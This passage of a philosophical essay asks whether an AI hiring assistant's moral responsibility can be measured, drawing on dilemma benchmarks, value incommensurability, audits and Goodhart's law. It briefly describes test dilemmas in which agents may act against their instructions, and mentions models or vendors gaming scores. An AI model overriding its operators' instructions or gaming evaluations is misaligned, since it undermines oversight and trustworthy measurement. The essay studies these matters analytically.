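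A different objection to the premise about moral facts is that software can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though there are no unicorns, so perhaps it can be right or wrong about morality without moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that people agree about what a unicorn looks like. Where people disagree, as they do about morality, the data record only some people's conventions.

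That is a good objection to a company that advertises its model as ethical, but it does little to undermine tests of requirements. An inspector who checks the hiring assistant against a legal limit needs to know what the law says, not whether the law is morally correct. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". For instance, the vendor could claim that the assistant meets its three published indicators of respect in chats with warehouse applicants in Kenya. An applicant could then see which indicators were used and object if she thought they were badly chosen.

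Testers can also do without correct answers altogether, contrary to the first premise. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine language models through three invented dilemmas without deciding what the models should do. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers reworded each dilemma in five ways, raised the stakes in five steps and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. They then scored four properties:

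- Stability: rewording the dilemma doesn't change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the model may change its mind, but it doesn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the model doesn't act in about half of the runs and hold back in the rest, as if it were tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: when extra information makes everyone concerned prefer the same permitted option, the model chooses it.

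The overall score is the geometric mean of the four. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma for eight of the nine models. This inconsistency can be recognized as a fault without a theory of ethics. However, three scripted dilemmas are a small sample, and newer models may be more consistent.

The method can detect some failures, but a good score doesn't show that an assistant acted responsibly. In a dilemma about whether to tell a customer how a financial company uses personal data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed the company's instruction to hold back. Their scores were nearly identical, at 0.81 and 0.80. Even an assistant that rejected every woman's application, regardless of the wording, would be perfectly stable and decisive.

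This asymmetry is the best reply to the argument from moral disagreement. People who can't agree on what a fully respectful assistant would do can still agree that it shouldn't lie about why it rejected somebody. They may agree for different reasons, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) checks separately whether models and people give the same moral verdict and whether they give similar grounds for it. If a model's grounds differ from people's, its agreement on the tested cases is weaker evidence that it will agree with them on new ones.

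Some researchers therefore score a model's reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral scenarios, using more than 23,000 criteria written by people, such as whether an answer mentions a particular consideration. Models may do better on these tests than on tests of consistency. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) scores four abilities separately and finds that even some smaller models do well when researchers elicit the reasoning properly. But a model could list every relevant consideration and still reverse its decision when somebody rewords the question. Writing the criteria also requires value judgements, so scoring the reasoning reduces the dependence on a single right answer but does not remove it.

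### No common unit

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in the New Statesman (2021), objects that AI treats values as quantities like length or weight, although they have no common scale. For example, two of the hiring assistant's duties concern carbon emissions and courtesy, which cannot be measured in the same unit. This would make responsibility unmeasurable only if ranking things required a common unit and measuring responsibility required an overall ranking.

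Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that things can be ranked without a common unit of value. Two things are incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good or related in any other positive way. Justice and mercy have no common unit, yet a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket. We can compare the two because we have specified a respect in which to compare them, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Similarly, we don't need an exchange rate between insults and energy to see that insulting a thousand applicants is morally worse than wasting one kilowatt-hour.

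Closer cases are harder. Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" in a stronger sense, for two options that aren't equally good even though neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains his example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist when neither seems better. If the careers were equal, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make the legal career better. But the rise doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the careers apparently weren't equal.

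Philosophers explain this in several ways. The person may not know enough about the two careers. "Better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no definite answer about which career is better. Chang proposes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On any of these views, a tester should hesitate before ranking the options precisely.

Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, apply the problem to recruitment. A technology company hiring an ethicist has to choose between Alex, a philosopher, and Connie, a computer scientist with industry experience. Suppose they are on a par, and one more publication would improve Alex without making him better than Connie. A single score can't represent this. If equal scores mean that neither candidate is better, Alex and Connie must have the same score, and so must the improved Alex and Connie.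 Alex and the improved Alex would then have the same score too, although the improved Alex is better.

One solution is to sort applicants into bands and treat everyone in a band as equally suitable. If the hiring assistant gave two applicants 0.90 and 0.89, recruiters would then see two strong applicants. Bands also have practical uses in law. Sahlgren and Laitinen cite a Finnish rule that lets employers favour an applicant from an underrepresented group among people with "roughly the same qualifications". But somebody has to set the limits, and excluding an applicant with 0.79 from a band that starts at 0.80 is no less arbitrary than a precise ranking.

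Some researchers also object to leaving the choice to software. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives are structurally unable to recognise incommensurable options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a system choosing between trade-offs must use hidden weights, break ties arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and that asking becomes impractical when there are many decisions. This difficulty is serious for software that ranks 30,000 applicants, but less so for a company that chooses a hiring assistant once every few years. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats such choices in development as a reason for the people affected to deliberate together.

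The remaining premise, that measurement requires an overall ranking, is the weakest. Testers can measure each duty in its own unit and set a minimum for each, as assessors do when they rate rights separately. They can also reject any assistant that is worse than a rival on every duty. This doesn't require weighting the duties, but it settles few comparisons. If scores on the four groups of duties were unrelated, one assistant would beat another on all four in only 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of pairs. A buyer comparing ten assistants could expect to settle about six of the 45 pairs this way. For the rest, somebody would have to judge which duties matter more, however good the measurements were.

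### Testing software for a human duty

Testing software for responsibility may seem a mistake, because software has no duties. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment, and that it is an error to treat it as a property of a technical tool. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) finds that AI development lacks medicine's shared aims, professional norms, tested methods and ways of holding people to account.

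Only people and institutions have duties, and whether they have met a duty depends on what they do with a system as well as on how it behaves. A test of the system alone examines only its behaviour, so no benchmark result proves that the vendor or the employer acted responsibly.

Testers can still measure responsibility, because they can examine institutions too. Suppose the employer says that recruiters check every ranking and correct mistakes. With the recruiters' consent, an auditor could add 40 invented applications to the files over several months and have the assistant rank each one far too low. The log might show that recruiters reviewed all 40, while the results showed that they corrected only six. The employer would have met a process criterion that requires reviews but failed a better one that requires correcting errors.

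Deng and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate safeguards as parts of real organisational work instead of concentrating on model outputs. Little research of this kind exists. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

The test of the recruiters wouldn't show why they missed 34 errors or whether the manager cares. That is a serious gap if responsibility means having a conscience. But a legal requirement usually concerns conduct, and an employer that corrects wrongful rejections only because it fears a fine has still corrected them. The test of the software also remains useful, because anyone who sells a ranking without testing it has neglected a duty, like a carmaker that never tests its brakes.

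### Measures that become targets

The last argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Under Campbell's law, which Jacobs describes as closely related, the pressure to meet the target also corrupts the activity the measure is meant to monitor, as when teachers teach to the test.

Someone who opposes measuring respect or dignity can argue from these effects that it would be better not to measure the most delicate duties at all. Rewards make people try to raise a score, which is often easier than performing the duty better, and duties without a score lose money and attention.

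How much people try to raise a score depends on what they gain. A vendor testing its own chatbot to find faults has little reason to cheat, but has much more if a contract depends on the result. The same problem can arise in training. A model could do well on Libert and colleagues' score by sticking rigidly to one preference, so they recommend using the score as a check and warn against using it as a training reward.

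A vendor can most easily raise its score without improving the assistant when there is one fixed measure. If the vendor avoids bad answers by sending every awkward question to a recruiter, measuring waiting times as well will reveal this. A regulator can also change the measures. Suppose it has five measures of respect and draws two at random each year, and the vendor has tuned the assistant to three of them. The chance that both measures come from those three is 3/5 × 2/4 = 30%, so the chance of drawing at least one of the others is 70% in any year and 91% over two years. This slows down gaming but doesn't stop it, because the vendor will eventually learn all five. Changing measures also makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

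The concern that unmeasured duties will be neglected is better supported, because researchers have spread their effort unevenly across the duties. But leaving another duty unmeasured wouldn't help the ones that already lack measures. An employer could instead list every duty in its public report, including those without a score, and name a manager who must report on each in words.

Refusing to measure a duty has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Jacobs points out that an organisation implements something even when nobody has agreed on a definition. If the employer has no measure of respect, its recruiters still decide how to treat applicants, each by a standard that applicants can't see. This discretion can allow for kindness, since a recruiter may notice that an applicant has just lost a parent, which no indicator covers. But it can also hide a preference for men in a manager who may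 sincerely believe that each decision was about merit. Counting the results for men and women would expose the pattern, and recruiters could still depart from a rule as long as they recorded why.

### Three hard cases

When an AI assistant rejects an application that no person has read, some faults in the rejection are easy to detect, such as a false reason, a mocking phrase or a broken link to a complaints page. Questionnaires can measure how many applicants felt dehumanised.

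A job applicant rejected by an AI system may think that the employer owes her the attention of a human being, however polite the message is. Another applicant may prefer a machine because no stranger will see her failures. They could agree about every fact of the process and still disagree about whether it was degrading, so no questionnaire will show which of them is right. A legislature could require a person to read each application before a rejection, and an auditor could then check whether employers comply. That check would be useful, but it would not show whether the legislature was right to require a human reader.

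A contested custom can be easier to deal with. German has a formal "Sie" and an informal "du", and companies that use "du" with applicants please some and annoy others. Suppose 60% of applicants want "Sie" and 40% want "du". An assistant that addresses everyone the same way can satisfy at most 60%, and no test can identify a single correct pronoun. If the assistant asks applicants which form they prefer, it can satisfy nearly everyone, and a tester can count how often it uses the form each person chose.

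Asking people which form of address they prefer works by changing the duty from following a custom to following individual wishes. A traditionalist might object that young people ought to use the formal German "Sie" with strangers whether or not they like it. A company advertising to young applicants on a bus can't ask each reader, so it must choose one form for everyone. It could use a survey to find out how many people each choice would annoy, but not how much weight a custom deserves when most young applicants no longer want it.

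Fairness to future generations can be measured only in part, because people disagree deeply about how much future harm should count. The vendor can estimate its emissions, and climate scientists can estimate the damage. To compare later damage with present benefits, economists usually apply a discount rate, which gives less weight to harms further in the future. At 1% a year, €1,000 of damage a century from now counts as €370 today. At 3%, it counts as €52. Part of the difference between the rates may reflect forecasts of economic growth, since richer people can bear a loss more easily. The rest may reflect a judgment about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count, which observation can't settle.

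People who don't exist yet can't fill in a questionnaire or help negotiate a threshold. But some of the vendor's choices would breach its duty to them however heavily future harm is discounted. In the earlier estimates, the largest models emitted about 13 times as much as a small one. If a small model answers applicants equally well and costs no more, choosing one of the largest would harm later generations without benefiting anyone today.

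### Where each duty belongs

In all three cases, measurement was most useful for detecting breaches and least useful for deciding what people owe each other. The table sorts the main duties by the claim that best fits each. Other duties depend on the judgements in the last three rows.

| Duty or judgement | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protect applicants' data in training | No agreed threshold | ε has an exact meaning, but the definition doesn't set an acceptable value |
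| Treat groups equally | No agreed threshold | Testers can count selections and errors, but people disagree about which gaps matter and how large they may be |
| Limit emissions | No agreed threshold | Testers can estimate kilograms, but nobody has agreed on a limit for an AI system |
| Choose applicants on merit | Poor proxy | Past decisions stand in for how applicants would do the job |
| Treat applicants with respect and leave choices to them | Poor proxy | Raters and simulated users stand in for applicants |
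| Follow undisputed customs | Poor proxy | Written lists stand in for what people do now |
| Be politically even-handed | Poor proxy | Pairs of answers stand in for effects on public debate |
| Avoid deepening inequality | No measure yet | A trial across whole towns could estimate the effect, but tests of the assistant can't |
| Avoid eroding languages and ways of life | No measure yet | Researchers can count speakers, but they have no established way to attribute a decline to one system |
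| Let applicants contest decisions effectively | No measure yet | Planted errors could provide a measure, but the usual evidence is only that a review took place |
| Decide whether a disputed custom deserves respect | Unmeasurable in principle | Surveys show who supports the custom, not whether they are right |
| Decide whether a machine may reject a person at all | Unmeasurable in principle | People can agree on all the facts and still disagree |
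| Weigh one duty against another | Unmeasurable in principle | The duties have no common unit, and close cases may have no single correct order |

Some duties can be tested without any of the four claims. For example, to check whether the assistant tells applicants that it is an AI, a tester can ask it.

Equal treatment is the hardest duty to classify because its classification depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity can be measured but has no agreed threshold. Equal opportunity also belongs partly with the duties that have only poor proxies, at least until employers can learn which rejected applicants were qualified.
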